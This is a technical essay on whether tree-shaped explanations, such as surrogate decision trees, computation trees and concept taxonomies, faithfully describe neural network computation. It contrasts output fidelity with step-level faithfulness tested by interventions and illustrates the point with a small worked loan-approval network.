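# Is Neural Network Computation Tree-Like Enough for Tree-Shaped Explanations to Be Faithful?

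## What a tree-shaped explanation says about a network

A tree-shaped explanation describes a neural network as a diagram that begins at a single point and whose branches divide but never rejoin. Such diagrams are common in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. They are easy to read because only one route connects each point to the start. One tree may show a series of questions about the input, another the order in which parts combine into an output, and another which concepts are special cases of others. A network can match one of these kinds of tree without matching the rest.

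### Layers, features and superposition

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into numbers and transforms those numbers in stages called layers. Each layer has many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the results, and applies a function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. These outputs are the layer's activations. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will detect.

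Transformers, the design behind current chatbots, keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment of the text. Every component adds its output to that list. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream after any layer as the sum of the encoded input and the outputs of all the components up to that point. This structure matters for tree-shaped explanations because it lets a component in layer 2 directly influence both layer 3 and layer 30.

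Single neurons sometimes have a clear meaning. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at one angle, or to dog heads in any pose. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which share no visual trait that would explain the response. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Many researchers now study features instead of neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed weighted mix of many neurons. The further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues also list a good deal of evidence for representations that no single direction captures.

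The best-known explanation for why one neuron serves several features is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions (one dimension per number in the list). A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but when *d* is large it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores the idea in very small networks, including one that has to store five features in two dimensions. Features packed this way interfere with one another. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a network can still work despite the interference if only a few features are active on any one input, because most features that could interfere are then not active together. In InceptionV1, for example, one layer contains a clean car detector,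 and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it, because they can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A tree whose nodes are single neurons would thus lump cats with cars. To get at features instead, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It works in two steps. An encoder takes the activations *x* and computes a strength *f*ᵢ, zero or positive, for each of *m* features, where *m* is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

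x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each *d*ᵢ is the direction of one feature, and *b* is a constant. In the common version, training minimizes the squared difference between *x* and x̂ plus a penalty that grows with the strengths and pushes most of them to zero.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any word fragment. One feature responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million fragments.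 Any tree built on such features inherits these gaps. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that a feature may misdescribe the computation even if people can interpret it or use it to steer a model. Standard training also imposes no hierarchy on the features, as Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) note in *Tree SAE*, so a tree over them has to come from a later analysis or from a change to the training.

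### Graphs and trees

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes with links between some pairs of them. A graph is directed if every link is one-way, and a directed graph is acyclic if following its links never leads back to the starting node. A single pass through a network forms a directed acyclic graph, since activations depend only on earlier activations. Researchers who look for a circuit are looking for the subset of this graph's components and links that is causally responsible for some behaviour.

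A rooted tree is a directed acyclic graph in which one node, the root, has no parent (no arrow leads into it) and every other node has exactly one parent. There is therefore exactly one route from the root to any other node, and a tree with *n* nodes has *n* − 1 links. Adding a link anywhere creates a second route.

A network with only four nodes can have no loops and still not be a tree. If A points to B and C, and both point to D, the arrows all run forward, but D has two parents and there are two routes from A to D. Making this a tree requires deleting a link or drawing D twice, once under B and once under C. Drawing D twice keeps every route but shows five nodes instead of four, and a reader would take the two copies of D for separate things.

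### Questions, parts, kinds and similarities

In the usual form of decision tree, described in a survey of methods that combine trees with networks (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022), each internal node tests whether an input value exceeds a threshold, the result determines which branch the input follows, and the leaf at the end gives the answer. Suppose a bank has a network that approves or rejects loans. A decision tree for it might first test whether the applicant's income exceeds 30,000, then, for applicants above that threshold, test whether existing debts exceed 10,000 and approve those whose debts do not. TREPAN, the first algorithm to extract such trees from networks, uses the trained network to label examples and then grows a tree, choosing at each node the test expected to add the most agreement with those labels. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The finished tree therefore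 describes which applicants get which answer, but doesn't show whether the network itself compares income with a threshold or does so before processing debt.

A computation tree shows how parts combine into an output. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "red apples are delicious", where "red" and "apples" combine into "red apples", which then combines with the rest. Information flows from the leaves to the root, so the one-parent rule means that each intermediate result goes into exactly one later step. In a tree like this, the representation of "red apples" also depends only on those two words.

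Murty and colleagues based a test on that last property. They compared a transformer's representation of each phrase in its sentence with the representation it produces when it can't draw on words outside the phrase, and they searched for the bracketing of the sentence that keeps the total difference small. They trained eight small transformers on three tasks, such as translating questions about US geography into logical formulas, and seven became more tree-like during training. When they trained on filling in missing words instead, none of the models moved closer to the correct grammatical trees. The positive result means that a tree-structured model could come close to the transformer's representations, but Murty and colleagues state that the transformer's own pattern of connections need not look like a tree.

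A taxonomy arranges concepts from broad to specific. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) puts "tennis" above "tennis racket" and "tennis serve". The presence of the specific concept typically implies the presence of the broad one. This relation is looser than in a biological classification, since a racket is not a kind of tennis. In a sparse autoencoder, it means that the tennis feature should be active whenever the racket feature is. Such a link describes only which features occur together. The taxonomy would look the same whether the network computed "tennis" from "tennis racket" or computed both from something earlier. A taxonomy also need not be a tree. Grandien and colleagues allow a concept several parents, so "tennis racket" could sit under both "tennis" and "sports equipment", whereas the autoencoder that Cao and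 colleagues built gives each feature one parent by design.

A dendrogram can be built from even less information, just a table of distances between items. The two closest items are joined into a group, then the next closest pair of items or groups, until everything is in one group. The height of each join shows the distance between the two things joined. Princeton University's *Hierarchical Clustering* groups professional basketball players by statistics such as assists and rebounds per game. The resulting diagram shows which players have similar statistics, but it doesn't show who passes to whom.

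The method returns a tree for any table of distances, even one that a dendrogram fits badly. Say A and B are 4 apart, A and C are 6 apart, and B and C are 8 apart. A and B join first, at height 4. If the distance between groups is the average over their members, C joins at height 7, so the diagram shows C equally far from A and B, although C is closer to A in the data. The *cophenetic* page of the R Documentation, a statistics package's manual, gives the rule of thumb that a dendrogram is arguably a fair summary when the heights of the joins correlate well with the original distances, and otherwise describes only what the clustering algorithm did.

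Even a dendrogram that fits perfectly does not show how a network computes. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses simplified networks in which every layer is linear. If two such networks solve a task optimally with the smallest possible weights, the similarities among internal representations are the same in both, although their individual neurons may not correspond at all. A dendrogram drawn from those similarities would therefore be the same for both networks.

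### Three senses of "hierarchical"

People often call neural networks hierarchical, which makes a tree sound like a more natural description than it is. Corominas-Murtra, Goñi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Origins of Hierarchy in Complex Networks*, point out that "hierarchy" can refer to order, levels, inclusion or control. For neural networks, it helps to distinguish three senses: arranged in layers, nested in groups, and tree-shaped.

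A transformer is hierarchical in that its layers run one after another. It is also nested, because each layer contains an attention module (the part that moves information between words) and each attention module contains several units called heads. Nested groups can always be drawn as a tree. *Measuring the Hierarchy of Feedforward Networks* (2010) gives the example of species within genera within families. But the links in such a tree mean "contains", and signals can still pass freely between members of different groups. In a transformer they do so through the residual stream, so its wiring is not tree-shaped.

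Corominas-Murtra and colleagues quantify the difference with a measure called treeness, which compares how uncertain a traveller's route would be going down the graph and going back up. In a tree with a root and four leaves, there are four ways down from the root and only one way up from any leaf, so the uncertainties, as entropies, are log 4 and 0. Treeness is the downward entropy minus the upward entropy, divided by the larger of the two. This gives 1 for a perfect tree and −1 for the same tree upside down. Two nodes on top, each with arrows to both of two nodes below, form a miniature of two fully connected layers in a neural network. Each top node has two routes down and each bottom node has two routes up, so both entropies are log 2. Treeness is therefore 0, midway between a tree and an upside-down tree, even though the network is strictly layered and has no loops. For larger graphs,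 the measure also averages over the smaller graphs that remain after stripping away outer nodes.

Real networks can also have few loops without being tree-like. Among the 125 networks that Corominas-Murtra and colleagues measured, electronic circuits had almost no loops, but their treeness was between −0.2 and 0.2. A cell lineage, the record of which cell divided into which, scored 0.95.

A neural network's wiring shows only which influences are possible, so it does not settle whether the network's computation is tree-shaped. After training, many links may contribute almost nothing to a given behaviour, and the ones that matter might form a tree. Or they might involve reuse, where one internal result feeds two or more later steps, or merging, where paths that separated earlier join again. A tree-shaped explanation can be checked against the network's outputs or its internal steps. Agreement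 with the outputs (fidelity) is fairly easy to measure. Agreement with the internal steps (faithfulness) is harder to test, because it requires changing those steps and observing what happens.

Evolutionary biologists faced a similar problem. They had long drawn the history of life as a tree in which every species descends from a single parent lineage. But some lineages have more than one source, because species can hybridize or transfer genes to one another, so biologists developed ways to measure how far their data depart from a tree.

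## Matching a network's outputs and matching its steps

A decision tree that explains a network is often a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network. A global surrogate imitates the network on all inputs, while a local one imitates it only on inputs close to a chosen case. Fitting a surrogate requires only the network's outputs, so the tree can match those outputs closely and still compute them in different steps.

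### Growing a tree from a network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, introduced TREPAN in the mid-1990s. The algorithm grows a decision tree to agree with a network's labels. Ordinary tree-growing methods run short of data near the bottom of the tree, because every test splits the examples into smaller groups. TREPAN therefore generates extra inputs and has the network label them. It samples each value according to how often it occurs in the training data, and each input must satisfy the tests on the path to the current node. In the experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 real or generated examples to choose each test.

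At each stage TREPAN expands the node with the highest score:

score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the estimated share of those inputs on which the tree already agrees with the network. If 40% of inputs reach a node and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, the node scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If 10% reach another node and the tree agrees on half of them, that node scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. A test can require that at least a given number of several conditions hold. For a loan, it might require two out of three: income above 30,000, debts below 10,000, and a permanent job. TREPAN stops growing the tree when each remaining leaf almost certainly holds inputs of one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

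They tested TREPAN on four data sets, using networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. For comparison, they also grew trees directly from the data with C4.5, a standard algorithm.

| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
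| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every data set and were small, with about 9 to 12 internal nodes on average. On the promoter data, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network, so on at least 1.9% of those examples the tree was right and the network was wrong.

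Other extraction methods of the time looked inside the network. Li and colleagues call these methods decompositional, and call methods like TREPAN pedagogical. Craven and Shavlik objected that the decompositional methods that work on ordinary networks treat every hidden unit as an on-off switch and typically produce sets of rules far too complex to understand. TREPAN got its short trees by ignoring the hidden units.

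Two decades later Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree on a network's output probabilities instead of its single best answer. The probabilities carry more information. A network that gives a handwritten digit a 70% chance of being a 3 and a 25% chance of being an 8 also conveys that the digit looks somewhat like an 8. In a soft tree, each internal node computes the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

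p = σ(x·w + b)

Here *x* is the whole input, *w* is a learned set of weights called a filter, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a fixed list of probabilities for the possible answers. Frosst and Hinton chose the size of the tree before training, then trained all the filters and leaves together so that the probabilities in the leaves an input was likely to reach came close to a blend of the true label and the network's probabilities. To classify an input, the tree uses the leaf the input is most likely to reach, and the explanation is the filters on the path to that leaf. Averaging over all the leaves made the tree slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then have to include every filter in the tree.

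On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a tree eight levels deep reached 94.45% accuracy when it learned from the true labels alone and 96.76% when it also learned from the network. The network itself reached 99.21%. On a data set of measurements of capital letters, learning from a group of networks raised a tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the networks reached 95.9%. These accuracies limit the possible fidelity, or how often a tree agrees with the networks it learned from. The letter tree was wrong on 19.0% of the test examples and the networks on 4.1%, so they must have disagreed on at least 14.9%. For the digits, the tree and the network must have disagreed on between about 2.5% and 4% of the test examples.

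Frosst and Hinton wrote that the tree imitates the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way". The network builds features out of earlier features, whereas every node of the tree applies its filter directly to the pixels. One node, for example, separates 3s from 8s by detecting ink in the two places where a 3 would have to be closed to make an 8. They proposed using the tree in place of the network, not as a description of it. The path through the tree is then the reason for the output, because the tree produced it.

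### Fidelity

Craven and Shavlik's definition of fidelity is still in use. For a network *N*, a tree *T* and test inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

fidelity = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[T(xᵢ) = N(xᵢ)]

The bracket is 1 when the two outputs are equal and 0 when they differ. If the outputs are numbers instead of classes, researchers often use R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Both measures depend on which inputs are tested, and neither takes into account the steps between input and output.

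Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, represent any model's behaviour as a causal diagram with two variables, an input and the output it causes. Decision trees and networks both have many nodes in between, but a fidelity test ignores these and compares only the two-variable diagrams. Their example is LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around one input. LIME's developers considered it an advantage that the method gives the same explanation for any two models with the same behaviour, whatever their internal structure. Geiger and colleagues conclude that LIME alone reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

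Surrogate fitting has become more exact since then, but it still works on outputs. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey the field and write the general task as choosing a surrogate *g* for a model *h* that minimizes

L(g, h) + λR(g)

*L* measures how much the two models' outputs differ, *R* measures how complicated the surrogate is, and λ sets the balance between them. Most surrogates, including TREPAN's trees and soft trees, only have to agree with the model on a finite set of examples. Algorithms can now find a provably best small tree for a data set, and Vidal and Ferry point out that these could also fit surrogates by using the model's outputs instead of the true labels.

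Another group of methods produces surrogates that give the same output as the original model on every possible input. Vidal and Ferry call these "faithful surrogates", but in this report's terms they have 100% fidelity and may not be faithful. The survey's main example comes from random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A 2020 algorithm by Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer compiles a forest into the smallest single tree with identical outputs. Finding that tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Some researchers require exact agreement only on plausible inputs.

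### The argument from fidelity

Anyone who reads a surrogate tree as an account of how the network decides relies on an argument like this:

1. The tree gives the same output as the network on nearly all inputs.
2. Two models that agree on nearly all inputs reach their outputs by the same steps.
3. Therefore, the tree's path for an input is the network's reason for its output.

A fidelity test can support the opening premise, at least for inputs like the ones in the test. The premise about shared steps is false even when the agreement is perfect. The loan tree from the bank example checks income against 30,000 first and debts against 10,000 second. Another tree could make the same checks in the opposite order. The two trees give the same answer for every possible applicant, so they have exactly the same fidelity to any network. But if an applicant has an income of 20,000 and debts of 15,000,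 the first tree refuses the loan after checking only the income, and the second refuses it after checking only the debts. If fidelity made a tree's path the network's reason, the network would have to refuse the loan because of income alone and also because of debts alone. It may well do neither, since it could make the two comparisons side by side and then combine them, or compute some mixture of income and debt that corresponds to no node in either tree.

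The single tree compiled from a random forest is a real case of the same kind. The forest counts votes and the tree does not, but they give the same output for every input. TREPAN provides another case. Craven and Shavlik note that it would work equally well on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores old examples and answers a new input by copying the answer of the most similar ones. If such a classifier gave the same answers as a network, TREPAN would extract the same tree from both (given the same random draws), even though the classifier does not follow a sequence of tests like the tree's.

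High fidelity isn't enough to make it likely that a tree shares the network's steps. TREPAN produces a tree from any model, so getting a tree is no evidence that the model's steps form one. A close fit shows only that a tree can express the network's function, or most of it. But a full account of the network's steps should also imply its outputs, so a tree that often gets those outputs wrong can't be a full account.

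### Testing the steps by changing them

Researchers usually test faithfulness by intervening on the network. They change one of its internal variables, make the matching change in the explanation, and compare the outputs. The theory behind this test is causal abstraction, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates with a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of shapes and has to decide whether the relation in one pair (same or different) is also the relation in the other. The correct answer is "yes" for two circles followed by two stars, and also for a circle and a square followed by a star and a triangle. It is "no" for two circles followed by a star and a triangle.

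One possible explanation is a computation tree with three steps. *B*₁ records whether the shapes in the left pair match, *B*₂ does the same for the right pair, and *C* checks whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

To test it on a network, a researcher starts with an input such as two circles followed by a star and a triangle. Here *B*₁ is "same", *B*₂ is "different", and the answer is "no". The researcher then runs the network on another input whose right-hand pair does match, copies the activations that supposedly hold *B*₂, and pastes them into the run on the original input. The equivalent change in the explanation is to set *B*₂ to "same", which changes the answer to "yes". If the explanation is faithful, the network should now also answer "yes", even though its input still shows a star and a triangle. This operation is called interchange intervention or activation patching. Researchers repeat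 it over many pairs of inputs to calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the explanation's.

The general condition for a perfect match is

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

*L* is the network and *H* the explanation. The map τ translates the network's states into states of the explanation, and ω translates each change to the network into a change to the explanation. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same state as translating the change and running the explanation. In practice the match is rarely perfect, so *Causal Abstraction* treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. The score depends on the similarity measure, the interventions tried and the method of averaging, so, like fidelity, it is only as general as the cases tested.

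Geiger, Harding and Icard report that, in a network trained on the shape task, researchers could not find separate groups of neurons that played the roles of *B*₁ and *B*₂. The researchers succeeded after rotating a layer's activation space, so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions instead of a set of neurons. The loan tree would need a similar test. A researcher would look for activations that carry the result of the debt comparison, replace them with those from an applicant with different debts, and check whether the decision changes for applicants with high incomes and stays the same for the rest.

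Interventions can distinguish between explanations that have the same fidelity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained small three-layer networks on a version of the shape task and compared three explanations that all give the correct answer on every input. The first computes both comparisons as separate steps. The second computes only the left-hand comparison separately and does everything else in one step. The third copies the first item and computes the answer in a single later step. With mappings limited to rotations and reflections, the two explanations that include a comparison matched the networks far better in the early layers than in the last one. The copying explanation stayed near 50%, about what guessing between two answers would give.

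Further experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the first item's identity is present in the activations despite that low score, and that the mappings they used were too weak to isolate it. The two good scores are compatible because an intervention test can support both a coarse explanation and a more detailed one. Here, the detailed explanation is that the networks compute both comparisons, and the coarse one is that they compute one of them and then finish the task.

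### Why the mapping needs limits

Every such test depends on a mapping between the network's activations and the variables of the explanation. If the mapping is flexible enough, it can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Geiger and colleagues give a small example of how this can start, using a circuit for the shape task in which one part records whether the left pair matches and another computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. No part records whether the right pair matches, but this can be recovered from the other two: if the answer is "yes", the right pair has the same relation as the left, and if it is "no", the opposite one. A reversible recoding therefore turns this circuit into the one with two separate comparisons. But setting *B*₁ in the recoded version means replacing whole functions in the original circuit instead of changing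 one value, and Geiger and colleagues ask whether anyone would want to say that the circuit really carries out the two comparisons.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
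- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that gives the right answers for the task perfectly matches the network under some reversible mapping of the network's layers, at least for interventions built from values that real inputs produce. If the mapping is unrestricted, passing the intervention test therefore requires little more than agreement on outputs, so a test meant to measure faithfulness measures fidelity instead.

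The proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists. That mapping may be an extreme case of overfitting, and it might not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings and tested them on held-out examples. On the shape task, the most complex mapping reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80% even for untrained networks with random weights.

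They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". In the explanation being tested, the model first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the answer. Flexible mappings matched this explanation perfectly to untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible mappings also matched it, though less accurately, to the trained 31-million and 70-million versions, which never learn the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the 410-million model had been fully trained.

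Most researchers use only linear mappings because they assume that networks represent features as directions. Researchers disagree about how safe this assumption is. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence, which they consider strong, that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues accept such a case in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, but they know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. A linear mapping might therefore miss a step that the network performs, while an unrestricted mapping can find steps that the network doesn't perform.

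Anyone who claims that a tree is faithful should therefore name the kind of mapping they used. It also helps to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network. If the tree matches the copy just as well, the match comes from the mapping, not from anything the network learned. The mapping's complexity is also informative, since in experiments by Sutter and colleagues, simpler mappings began to work as training went on.

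### When matching the outputs is enough

Some users of a surrogate don't need to know the network's steps. A regulator may want to find out which applicants a bank's network turns down, or whether it treats two similar groups differently. A tree that agrees with the network on 95% of recent applicants gives a readable summary of those decisions, and it is just as useful if the network works in an entirely different way from the tree. The regulator can also check any case by running the network itself.

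Even for this purpose, average fidelity can be misleading, because a tree with 96% fidelity could disagree with the network on every member of a group that makes up 4% of the applicants. The bigger risk is with unfamiliar inputs, because agreement on the test data gives no particular reason to expect the tree and the network to agree there.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that fidelity can drop sharply outside the range of the training data. Its surrogates are linear models, not trees, and it measures fidelity by R². Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only data from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 within that range but 0.289 in the lowest tenth of incomes. In the highest tenth, fidelity stayed near 0.65 even though the surrogate went from predicting actual prices clearly worse than the network to predicting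 them better.

Eshbaugh's title refers to the gap between imitating a network and capturing what makes it good at its task, which is different from the gap between outputs and steps. On data about medical insurance costs, the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored only 0.67. The surrogate therefore reproduced most of the network's behaviour but lost its advantage over the linear model. It is unclear how far this result applies to trees. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the surrogate trees did better than trees trained directly on the data, perhaps because TREPAN could query the network for as many extra examples as it needed.

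Fidelity also doesn't measure how well a tree predicts what happens when someone alters the network. An engineer who edits a network's activations to stop it from using an applicant's postcode has to know where and how the network uses the postcode. A tree that tests the postcode near the root shows only that the postcode helps predict the network's decisions.

### Training a network to be easy to imitate

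Instead of fitting a better tree, one can change the network so that a small tree fits it. This is called tree regularization. During training, the network pays a penalty for being hard to imitate:

total loss = prediction error + λ × average path length

The method finds the average path length by running the network on a set of inputs, fitting a decision tree to its predictions, and counting how many tests an input passes through on average before it reaches a leaf. If half the inputs pass through one test and half through three, the average is 2. The fitted tree does not change smoothly as the network's weights change, so ordinary training cannot use the path length directly. A small additional network therefore learns to estimate it from the main network's weights.

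A single tree for all inputs often forces the network to become too simple. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues instead fitted a separate tree for each of several regions chosen in advance, such as intensive-care patients grouped by severity of illness. They concentrated the penalty on the regions with the longest paths. In a test on artificial data with few and noisy training examples, this cut the average path from 17.9 tests to 8.2 and raised accuracy from 83% to 93%. On six data sets, including two from medicine, the fidelity of the resulting trees ranged from 87.6% to 91.0% and averaged 89%.

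Wu and colleagues wanted less than perfect fidelity, so that the network could depart from its tree on difficult cases. A network that always matched its tree would have learned nothing beyond what the tree can express. As a result, the tree's output differs from the network's for about one input in nine, and these may be the cases in which a doctor most wants an explanation. Still, the specialists who looked at the trees found them useful. An intensive-care doctor confirmed that a patient's mental status was a key factor in predicting who needs ventilation, and noticed similarities between trees that suggested a better way of dividing the patients.

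None of this shows that the training made the network's steps more tree-like. The path length depends only on the network's predictions, so two networks with identical predictions have the same path length, even if one works through a sequence of tests and the other combines all its inputs at once. Training with the penalty does change the weights, and therefore the steps. It might favour simpler steps, if a function that a small tree can express is also easier for a network to compute in a tree-like way. But the measures that Wu and colleagues report (accuracy, path length and fidelity) all come from outputs. Settling the question would require training networks with and without the penalty and running the same interventions on both.

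Another option is to use the readable model to make some of the decisions. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models in which a short list of rules handles the inputs in one region and a black box handles the rest. Within that region, the rules are both the computation and the explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe how the model decides. The black box's decisions on all other inputs still have to be explained separately.

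## Reused parts and joining paths

When a network reuses parts or merges paths, a tree can misrepresent how the network's parts depend on one another, even if the tree gets every output right. A network small enough to check by hand can do both.

Suppose the bank's network has four inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: *x*₁ (income above 30,000), *x*₂ (debts below 10,000), *x*₃ (a permanent job) and *x*₄ (a guarantor). It works in four steps:

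- p = x₁ AND x₂ (the applicant passes a basic check)
- f = p AND x₃ (passes the check and has a permanent job)
- g = (NOT p) AND x₄ (fails the check but has a guarantor)
- y = f OR g (the bank approves the loan)

Ordinary neurons can do this with ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero: *p* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), *f* = ReLU(*p* + *x*₃ − 1) and *g* = ReLU(*x*₄ − *p*). The output is *f* + *g*, because *f* and *g* are never both 1.

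### What breaks each kind of tree

Because *p* goes into both *f* and *g*, the network breaks the one-parent rule of a computation tree. The two paths from *p* then meet at *y*. In a network with a single output, the paths from a reused part always merge if both uses affect the output, because they both end there. If the bank's network had *f* and *g* as two separate outputs, it would still reuse *p*, but the paths would never meet.

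To turn this computation into a tree, we have to draw *p* and its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ twice, once under *f* and once under *g*. This increases the number of nodes from 8 to 11.

In a decision tree, a link stands for the answer to a question, so the reuse of *p* does not show up in that form. But different answers can lead to the same remaining question. An applicant with a low income needs a guarantor, and so does an applicant with a high income and high debts. A diagram could send both to one question about guarantors, but a tree's branches can't join, so the question has to appear twice.

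A taxonomy is not a tree if a concept has two parents. Whenever *p* is active, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both active, so "passes the basic check" belongs under both "income above 30,000" and "debts below 10,000". A tree has to drop one of these links or list *p* twice. The same problem occurs whenever a network combines two features with AND and neither implies the other.

### Counting the extra links

For a graph in one connected piece, a simple count shows how far it is from having no rejoining paths:

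extra links = edges − nodes + 1

A tree scores 0. The loan network has 8 edges and 8 nodes, so it has one extra link. Deleting any one of the four links on the loop between *p* and *y* would leave a tree, but it would also remove part of what the network does. Without the link from *p* to *g*, for instance, *g* would equal *x*₄, and anyone with a guarantor would get a loan. The pruned version would be wrong on only one of the 16 possible inputs (an applicant who passes the basic check and has a guarantor but no permanent job). Its fidelity would be about 94%, although it leaves out one of the two uses of *p*.

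One weakness of the count is that it ignores the direction of the arrows, so it misses reused parts whose paths never rejoin. The version of the loan network with separate outputs *f* and *g* has 7 nodes and 6 edges, which gives 0 extra links even though *p* still feeds two steps.

It is also a poor measure of how large the graph becomes when written out as a tree. For example, ten copies of a four-node diamond, in which A points to B and C and both point to D, can be arranged in two ways. If all ten hang side by side from one root, the graph has 10 extra links and 41 nodes, and the written-out tree has 51 nodes. If they form a chain, with the bottom of each diamond as the top of the next, the graph again has 10 extra links, but its 31 nodes become 4,093 in the tree, because each diamond doubles the number of copies of everything below it.

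Neural networks have many layers and a great many links. A fully connected network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 301 nodes and 19,800 more links than a tree with 301 nodes. Expanded into a computation tree, it would have 1,010,101 nodes. This tree includes every connection in the network, even those that don't matter for a given behaviour.

### Is a tree with copies wrong?

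One can object that a tree with repeated parts is still correct. Copying *p* changes no result, and every route through the original network survives in the copy. The smallest decision tree for the loan network is also easy to read:

- Is income above 30,000?
  - No: is there a guarantor? Approve if yes, refuse if no.
  - Yes: are debts below 10,000?
    - No: is there a guarantor? Approve if yes, refuse if no.
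    - Yes: is there a permanent job? Approve if yes, refuse if no.

It has five tests, and its fidelity is 16 out of 16. The objection is right for someone who only wants to know which applicants get a loan.

The copies become a problem when someone changes the network. Suppose an engineer switches *g* off, so that it always gives 0. The network now refuses everyone who fails the basic check, and its answer changes for six inputs. To make the same change in the tree, the engineer has to replace two guarantor tests with "refuse", one for applicants with low incomes and one for applicants with high incomes and high debts, and nothing in the tree links the two tests.

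| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Original network | Network with g off | Tree, only low-income copy edited | Tree, only high-debt copy edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

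The other ten inputs get the same answer in all four columns. Editing only the low-income copy therefore leaves the tree wrong on 2 of the 16 inputs, and editing only the high-debt copy leaves it wrong on 4. A reader who thought the low-income test was a separate rule about low earners would not expect the engineer's change to affect anyone else.

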